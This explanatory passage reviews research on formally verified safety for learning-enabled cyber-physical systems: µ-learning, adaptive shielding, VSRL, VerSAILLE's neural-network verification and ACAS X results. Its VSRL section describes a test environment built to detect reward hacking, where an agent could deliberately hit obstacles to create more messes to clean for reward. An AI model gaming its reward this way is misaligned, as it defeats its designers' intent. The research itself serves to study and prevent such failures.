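In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) acknowledges that if all the assumptions in every model are completely wrong, no amount of analysis will make the system safe and "magic is needed instead". µ-learning addresses the narrower problem of not knowing which of several models is right.

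### Choosing actions that reveal the right model

The basic algorithm learns only from the car's ordinary driving. In the example, accelerating provides no information about the brakes, because both models predict the same motion. The car therefore has to brake to tell the models apart before it can accelerate more freely.

Fulton and Platzer's active version does this deliberately, by looking for a permitted action whose result the candidate models predict differently. An adjustable elimination rate determines how often the algorithm runs such an experiment instead of letting the learner pursue its reward. The experiments must still be safe under all the remaining candidates.

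If every wrong model can be refuted in every state by some safe action, the probability of keeping any wrong model falls towards zero over time. This condition is strong, and even the example doesn't meet it, because if the disturbance makes the car slow at exactly 5 m/s², the measurement fits both models.

Without the condition, active experimentation can reach a point where it can no longer rule out a wrong model. Fulton and Platzer give a small counterexample in which the controller can set a quantity *x* to 0 or 1, but can choose 1 only at the start. Under the three candidate models, *x* then stays constant, grows at a rate of 5, or grows at a rate equal to *x*. If *x* really stays constant, setting it to 1 would refute both wrong models, but setting it to 0 refutes only the model with a rate of 5, because *x* would also stay at 0 under the third model. Setting *x* to 0 counts as a successful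 experiment because it eliminates a candidate, but the controller cannot set *x* to 1 afterward, so it cannot eliminate the other wrong model.

### Adding candidates without starting again

The theorem is only useful if the engineer can supply enough candidate models, and writing a proof for each from scratch would take a lot of work. Fulton and Platzer instead use a verification-preserving model update, a procedure that turns a model and its proof into a new model with a new proof. The update can change the differential equations, the controller and the proof together. KeYmaera X stores a proof as a script, so a program can edit the script and the prover can check the result.

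The simplest update replaces a symbol with a measured value. The proof for the car holds for any braking rate *B* greater than the largest disturbance, so an engineer obtains the models for 4 and 6 m/s² by substituting these numbers throughout. Other updates in Fulton and Platzer's library make larger changes:

- One adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and makes the controller's conditions stricter to allow for it.
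- One makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. The new controller has to keep clear of the whole circle, and the update adds steps to the proof that describe circular motion.
- One replaces a worst-case bound with a closer approximation, which makes the controller less cautious.
- One starts without any model. It takes recorded data and a safety requirement, finds linear differential equations that fit the data, and derives a controller and a proof.

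Observations can suggest how the world behaves, but they can't establish that a controller is safe. The update therefore uses data or an engineer's guess to propose equations, then derives the controller from those equations and the requirement. If the data are misleading, the proof will still be correct, but it will rely on equations that don't describe the real system.

Updates also weaken the theorem's assumption, because the accurate model no longer has to be in the original set as long as some sequence of updates leads to it. Fulton and Platzer suggest applying every available update to every model, up to a fixed number of rounds. Five updates applied for up to three rounds could turn one model into 156 candidates. Each extra candidate makes it more likely that an accurate one is present, but may also forbid more actions. This takes so much computation that Fulton and Platzer recommend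 doing it at design time, so a car on the road would normally have to choose among models that engineers had prepared.

### The 2019 test

Fulton and Platzer compared µ-learning with JSC in another cruise-control simulation. An unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and braking. The factor stayed constant within each episode of up to 100 steps but could change between episodes. They used updates to add the factor to the model and let µ-learning identify its value.

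Over 1,000 training episodes, µ-learning never crashed and earned much more reward than JSC, which crashed 204 times. JSC's crashes suggest that a persistent error in the car's response is far more dangerous than the occasional jumps in the 2018 experiment, although Fulton and Platzer counted crashes during training in this experiment and crashes of finished policies in the 2018 one.

The test confirms the theorem under favourable conditions, because Fulton and Platzer designed it around a set of models that included the true one. They also approximated continuous motion in discrete steps and translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's output into Python. The proof would not cover a mistake in the translation. They suggest VeriPhy as a way to remove this gap, but they did not use it in the experiment.

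In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of candidate models between tasks, so a model discarded at the intersection was available again at the crosswalk. However, the engineer has to show that each task can start safely from any state in which the previous one can end.

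### Bounds that tighten with measurement

µ-learning needs a finite list of models and has no statistical treatment of noisy sensors. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, address both problems. Platzer is a co-author of the work, which Feng and colleagues presented in October 2025 at OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages.

They replace the list with a range. In one example, a train told to accelerate at *u* actually accelerates at θ*u* + φ, where θ and φ are unknown, so the controller uses bounds on them. With a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, it can calculate the weakest braking the train might deliver. One proof covers all values of the bounds, so the train can tighten them as it travels without a new proof. The engineer must also show that tighter bounds never turn a permitted state into a forbidden one.

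If the learner proposes an unsafe action, the shield substitutes a fallback such as full braking. The proof must show that at least one safe action always exists while the bounds hold.

Noisy measurements can't give certain bounds, so Feng and colleagues allow a small total probability of error, the safety budget. Each new estimate spends part of it. For sensor errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* measurements needs a safety margin of

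*z* × σ / √*n*,

where *z* depends on how much of the budget the estimate spends.

Suppose a car's brakes deliver an unknown fixed rate of at least 4 m/s², there is no disturbance, and the sensor's σ is 0.5 m/s². If we allow a 10⁻⁸ chance that the estimated lower bound is too high, *z* is about 5.6. One reading of 6 m/s² then gives a lower bound of only 3.2 m/s², which is worse than the 4 m/s² the engineer already knew. Twenty-five readings that average 6 m/s² raise the bound to about 5.4 m/s², and the braking distance that the car must assume at 20 m/s falls from 50 metres to about 37.

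A learner could take many readings and use only the favourable ones. Feng and colleagues prevent this by making it choose which readings to combine before it sees their values, and forbidding it to reuse a reading in a later round. Within these rules, it can learn when to use its budget, and a poor choice reduces performance but not safety.

The method also handles quantities that vary from place to place, such as the slope of a railway track. The engineer specifies how quickly the slope can change, and the shield adds a margin to each measurement. This margin grows with the distance from where the train took the measurement. Combining more readings reduces noise but includes more distant ones, so the best number to combine depends on the track.

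Under the resulting theorem, a run is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget. This differs from "Safe AI for CPS", in which Fulton and Platzer wanted to cover every possible disturbance. The proof about motion and control still covers every possibility within the bounds, and probability enters only through the measurements. The budget applies to each run, so at 10⁻⁷ per episode, the guarantee allows a total risk of up to 1 in 2,500 over 4,000 training episodes.

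Feng and colleagues compared adaptive shields with fixed ones in the style of JSC and with unshielded learners:

| Simulation | Return, unshielded | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Training crashes, unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train hauling goods over a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, smoother slopes and high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
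| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

The figures are averages over three training runs, and "return" is the total reward in an episode after training. Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The fixed shield had low returns because it always assumes the worst, and the adaptive shield recovered between about half and nearly all of the lost return in the train and aircraft simulations.

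The robot had to find and cross a bridge over a river, using a lamp that lit only a small area. It learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. The robot learned to seek information because it couldn't earn its reward otherwise, whereas µ-learning has a special rule for choosing informative actions. In the aircraft simulation, the learner worked out whether the other aircraft was following the ACAS X rules, and avoided drastic manoeuvres if it was.

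The shields added less than 15% to training time. The four case studies required 32 proofs. Of these, 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help, and an experienced KeYmaera X user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

All of this took place in simulators that satisfied the shields' assumptions. On a real railway, the engineer would have to justify the limit on how quickly the slope changes and the assumed distribution of the sensor errors, and a mistake in either could produce false bounds. The shield consists of a program that estimates the bounds, a controller monitor and a fallback, none of which checks whether the train's motion fits the assumed range of models. To detect a mismatch, the engineer would have to add a model monitor and decide what the train should do when that monitor evaluates to false.

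## Do the guarantees survive learned perception and larger systems?

The examples so far assume that the car has an accurate distance to the obstacle. A real car usually relies on a neural network to estimate this distance, and a wrong estimate can make the car unsafe even if the proof about braking is correct. "Safe AI for CPS" acknowledges that formally specifying correct perception "remains an open problem". Nobody can state which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian as precisely as an engineer can state, in one line, that a car must stay short of an obstacle.

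Fulton and Platzer cited partial results, such as a method by Dvijotham and colleagues for proving that a neural network's answer stays the same when an attacker slightly alters its input. Such a proof doesn't show that the answer is correct, because the answer would also stay the same in a network that labels every image "empty road". Fulton and Platzer hoped that researchers would eventually combine proofs about perception with proofs about control, so that a single argument covered everything from the camera to the brakes.

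### Three assumptions that fail in practice

In their 2019 workshop paper, Fulton and colleagues listed three assumptions behind existing proofs that break down in real autonomous systems:

- The machine already has a symbolic description of the world, such as the positions of all relevant obstacles to within some error.
- The designer has a model of how every agent makes decisions, including other drivers. The model may leave their choices open, but it must include everything they might do.
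- The designer's model of motion is accurate enough to predict how each action will affect positions and speeds.

The first assumption is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the notation. In a model of a car approaching a stop sign, the sign's position is simply a number, *m*. A real car has to find the sign and work out that it must stop at *m*.

An engineer could satisfy the second assumption with a model that allows other people to do anything physically possible, but a car that always allows for a pedestrian stepping out from any point on the kerb can hardly move. Useful models therefore exclude some possible behaviour, and the proof doesn't cover that behaviour. µ-learning and adaptive shielding address the third assumption, as long as the engineer has supplied the right candidates or bounds.

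FOSSIL, the program that played *Road Runner*, was a first attempt to work without the symbolic description. It found the car and the coyote by comparing parts of the screen with stored pictures of them. Fulton and colleagues noted that this did nothing to ensure the vision system was robust. They suggested properties that engineers might try to prove about vision, such as that objects don't vanish when something passes in front of them, or that certain changes in lighting make no difference.

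Many of these properties concern sequences of images, and no existing tool suited them. Provers such as KeYmaera X can handle change over time, but typically for systems with only 10 to 15 differential equations. Tools for verifying neural networks that process images can handle far larger inputs, but they don't model how a scene changes.

### Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) replaced the stored pictures with a trained detector. Its system, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), needs one picture of each dangerous object and one of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random positions and angles, and the detector learns to find their centres in these artificial images. This training happens before reinforcement learning begins, so it involves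 no risky actions.

The learner then uses the whole image to choose an action. The detector extracts the positions of the dangerous objects, and a controller monitor from a KeYmaera X proof checks the action against them. If the action fails the check, VSRL replaces it with a randomly chosen permitted action.

Because the learner sees the whole image, it can pursue goals that the safety model leaves out. In *Road Runner*, the bird seed matters for the score but not for safety, so nobody has to train a detector to find it.

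Choosing the replacement at random makes the result of a forbidden action less predictable, which Hunt and colleagues expected to discourage the learner from trying it. If VSRL always substituted braking, the learner would have no reason to distinguish a forbidden action from braking.

They proved that VSRL is safe if its assumptions hold. They also proved that an algorithm that would converge to the best policy on its own will converge to the best safe policy with VSRL. To the learner, VSRL is a different environment where forbidden actions have random but permitted effects. Suppose accelerating is forbidden in some state, and the policy there accelerates with probability 0.6, holds its speed with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.1. VSRL divides the 0.6 equally between the other two actions, so the car holds its speed with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. Every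 policy under VSRL therefore behaves like some safe policy in the original environment, and the learner can still reach every safe policy.

Hunt and colleagues tested VSRL in four simulated environments by running proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the guard. In the first, the program collects X shapes and avoids O shapes. The second is adaptive cruise control, and the third requires the program to reach a goal without touching any obstacles.

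The fourth tests reward hacking, in which a program earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The program earns reward for clearing up messes, but when it hits an obstacle, new messes replace the obstacle, so it could hit obstacles deliberately to have more to clear up.

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
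| X and O shapes | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clearing up messes | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The figures are medians over at least four runs, and the counts of unsafe actions cover all of training. VSRL avoided every unsafe action and lost almost no reward. In cruise control it earned far more than PPO. This improves on JSC's 2018 result, in which the car nearly always fell behind.

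The last two environments are less informative about performance because neither method learned the task well. In the fourth, PPO took 3,819 unsafe actions and still finished with slightly less reward than VSRL. The experiment therefore doesn't show how VSRL would compare with a program that had learned to increase its reward by hitting obstacles.

### How mild is the bound on detection error?

Hunt and colleagues assume that the detector places every relevant object within a known distance ε of its true position. They call this assumption, together with those about motion and control, "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". Four researchers who also worked on VSRL had written in the 2019 workshop paper that it is difficult to characterize what makes a vision system correct.

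The bound makes the problem more manageable by replacing the vague requirement that a car should see correctly with a number the control proof can use. If the detector can misplace the car and the obstacle by up to 1 metre each, the measured gap can be wrong by up to 2 metres. The car that needs 40 metres to brake from 20 m/s must then have a measured gap of more than 42 metres. Engineers have to add this margin to the requirement themselves, because the safety theorem formally concerns the positions the detector reports.

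A small error in position can also become a large error in speed. Suppose a car estimates the speed of the vehicle ahead from two measurements of its position, taken half a second apart. If each measurement can be wrong by 1 metre, the speed estimate can be wrong by 4 m/s.

A more serious difficulty arises when the detector misses an object. VSRL's detector reports an object only if its estimated probability is at least 0.5. If a pedestrian scores 0.49, the detector reports no position to add a margin to, and the monitor permits actions as if the road were clear. The assumption rules this out by requiring a position for every relevant object. That is reasonable in a simulator with a few simple shapes that always look alike, but on a street at night it is most of what an engineer would need to prove.

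Testing could support the assumption, but that brings back the statistical problem that proof was supposed to reduce. Suppose a detector makes no error larger than ε on 5,000 independent test images. The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles then gives 95% confidence only that the chance of a larger error is below 0.06% per image. At ten images a second, the detector's error could still exceed ε about once every three minutes.

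Images are much easier to collect than miles of driving, so an engineer can improve on this figure. But errors in real driving tend to cluster, because low sun that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next.

Hunt and colleagues call absolute safety with untrusted perception "epistemologically challenging" and recommend testing VSRL's detectors against adversarial images as a next step. VSRL also has a controller monitor but no model monitor.

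### Proving the network safe before it runs

JSC and VSRL treat the learned policy as a black box and check its actions one at a time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead prove in advance that a finished network never chooses a forbidden action. Their method, VerSAILLE, works as follows:

1. An engineer verifies a simple controller and derives its controller monitor, as for JSC.
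2. VerSAILLE combines the monitor with the proof's invariant into a question: is there any state satisfying the invariant in which the network's output fails the monitor?
3. A program for verifying neural networks searches all such states at once.
4. If there are none, the original safety proof also covers the machine with the network as its controller, for any length of time.

For the car and the stationary obstacle, the invariant at 20 m/s requires a gap of more than 40 metres, and accelerating requires more than 56.6 metres. The verifier therefore has to show that the network never accelerates at any gap between 40 and 56.6 metres, and do the same for the corresponding range at every other speed.

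Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Mosaic to overcome this. It divides the possible inputs into regions, replaces curved boundaries with straight segments that err on the side of caution, and passes the simplified problems to an existing verifier.

The verifier may find a violation that exists only because of the straight segments, so Mosaic checks it against the exact condition. This is feasible because the networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Within a small enough region, such a network is a linear function.

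Teuber and colleagues tried the method on three problems. For adaptive cruise control, it took between 47 and 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its unsafe regions. For the second problem, they trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in randomly sampled wind. The network performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail. This supports Fulton and Platzer's 2018 argument that sampling typical conditions isn't enough.

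The third problem was a set of neural networks that other researchers had built for ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. A separate network handles each previous advisory to the pilot. Teuber and colleagues examined eight of them for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level:

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Hours of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 |
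| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

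In one case, the network told the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The number of regions doesn't measure how likely a collision is, since regions differ in size and some encounters are rarer than others. When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, a non-exhaustive search found unsafe advice even from the two networks that had passed.

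If a network is proved safe in advance, no filter has to overrule it in operation. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, regards frequent intervention by monitors as undesirable, and notes that existing filters confine learning to options that engineers have already verified. But VerSAILLE's guarantee applies to one network, so retraining means verifying again, whereas JSC's guarantee covers any policy. Mitsch proposes combining verification with monitors. The verifier would find the regions where a network is unsafe, and monitors would enforce safety there while the machine runs.

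VerSAILLE still depends on the assumptions from 2019. Its networks receive positions and speeds as numbers, so the proof doesn't cover perception. In the cruise-control model, the car ahead drives at constant speed, so a guarantee for "any length of time" no longer holds if that car brakes.

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units. Other tools handle hundreds of thousands, but they check only small changes to particular inputs, which isn't enough to prove something about every state the car can reach.

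### Scale, specifications and perception in 2026

Robots now often run on much larger models. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many verification tools still work only on fairly small networks with simple designs, while the leading robot policies use transformers and diffusion models. Researchers have begun to adapt their tools to these designs, but most methods that calculate every state a machine could reach have succeeded only in small simulations of systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

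Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees in exchange for scale. For instance, a method might prove that a robot is safe with high probability for a short time, and keep checking as it moves. Adaptive shielding already made a similar concession by allowing a small amount of error. Run-time monitors work on real robot arms, but these monitors often check for unusual behaviour or known kinds of failure without using a formal requirement.

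Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a model with finitely many states can represent the environment faithfully. This supports Fulton and Platzer's preference for differential equations over the coarse models behind temporal-logic shields. But Manganaris and colleagues also observe that complete, correct specifications become harder to write as systems become harder to model.

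In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for machines that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as those that process both language and images. They call verifying an entire foundation model "technically remote", and they doubt that anyone could specify what to verify for many open-ended tasks. For example, "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone decides what distance is safe in which conditions.

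To address the perception problem, Zheng and colleagues have the machine convert what it sees into an explicit description of objects and their relations, with the uncertainty and evidence attached to each item. Later software could then treat an uncertain detection of a pedestrian differently from a certain one. They admit that the description may still be wrong. If it omits a pedestrian, all the reasoning that follows can be formally correct but not match the actual scene. The problem left open in 2018 therefore remains unsolved, although researchers now have a clearer idea of what information about perception the control software needs.

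### Is provable safety worth pursuing?

These difficulties lead to a general objection. A proof applies to a model of a machine and its surroundings, and the real machine can still have an accident if the model is wrong. The more a system relies on learned perception and the behaviour of strangers, the more its safety depends on assumptions that no prover checks. A sceptic could accept every theorem about JSC, VSRL and VerSAILLE and still expect most serious accidents to have causes the theorems don't cover.

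Fulton and colleagues anticipated this pessimism in 2019 and called it "premature". They pointed out that formal methods had already produced strong guarantees for operating-system kernels, cryptographic protocols and drone control software. They also relied on their argument against certification by mileage alone.

The comparison with kernels is weaker than it looks, because a kernel receives exact inputs and its designers can specify exactly how it should handle them. Waymo's record has since weakened the argument about mileage, at least for injuries.

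Zheng and colleagues give a more modest reply that does not require proving the whole system safe. Engineers would verify the parts whose correctness they can state precisely, test the rest, and let a powerful learned controller act only while a monitor finds that the conditions for trusting it hold. If those conditions no longer hold, a simpler, verified controller takes over and might brake or, in a drone, hover.

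This answers the objection about scale, since nobody has to verify the large model, but it only partly answers the objection about perception. A verified emergency brake doesn't help if it relies on the same detector that missed the pedestrian, so the fallback needs sensors that fail in different circumstances, or a rule such as slowing down whenever visibility is poor. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can detect a violation only if it receives the relevant facts. They also treat thresholds that engineers set by testing as empirical evidence rather than part of the proof.

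The remaining guarantee is conditional, and its value depends on how well engineers can check the conditions. A model monitor can detect worn brakes in half a second, but if the perception system misses a pedestrian, there may be no sign of trouble before the collision.

### Fulton's later work

In December 2025, Fulton and his IBM colleague Hendrik Strobelt presented Mellea, a library for programming with language models, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. According to its package page, Mellea is open source and began at IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

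Fulton and Strobelt, in *Introduction to Generative Computing*, describe language model output as often unpredictable and incorrect. Many existing tools handle this by letting the model direct the work, which Fulton and Strobelt think makes systems hard to debug and maintain. Mellea returns control to the programmer, who divides a task into small parts and treats the model as one component of an ordinary program.

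In an interview with IBM Research, Strobelt called the central pattern "instruct-validate-repair". A programmer might ask for an engaging office party invitation of no more than 100 words. The program checks the draft against both requirements, and if the draft fails either one, the model tries again. Fulton gave the example of a legal brief, where a program can extract each citation, look up whether the case exists and reject the citation if it doesn't.

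Like VSRL, a citation checker tests a learned model's output before it is used. But looking up a citation requires no model of physical motion and no proof about what will happen next. A program can also discard a bad draft before anyone relies on it, whereas a car's controller can't undo acceleration that has already happened.
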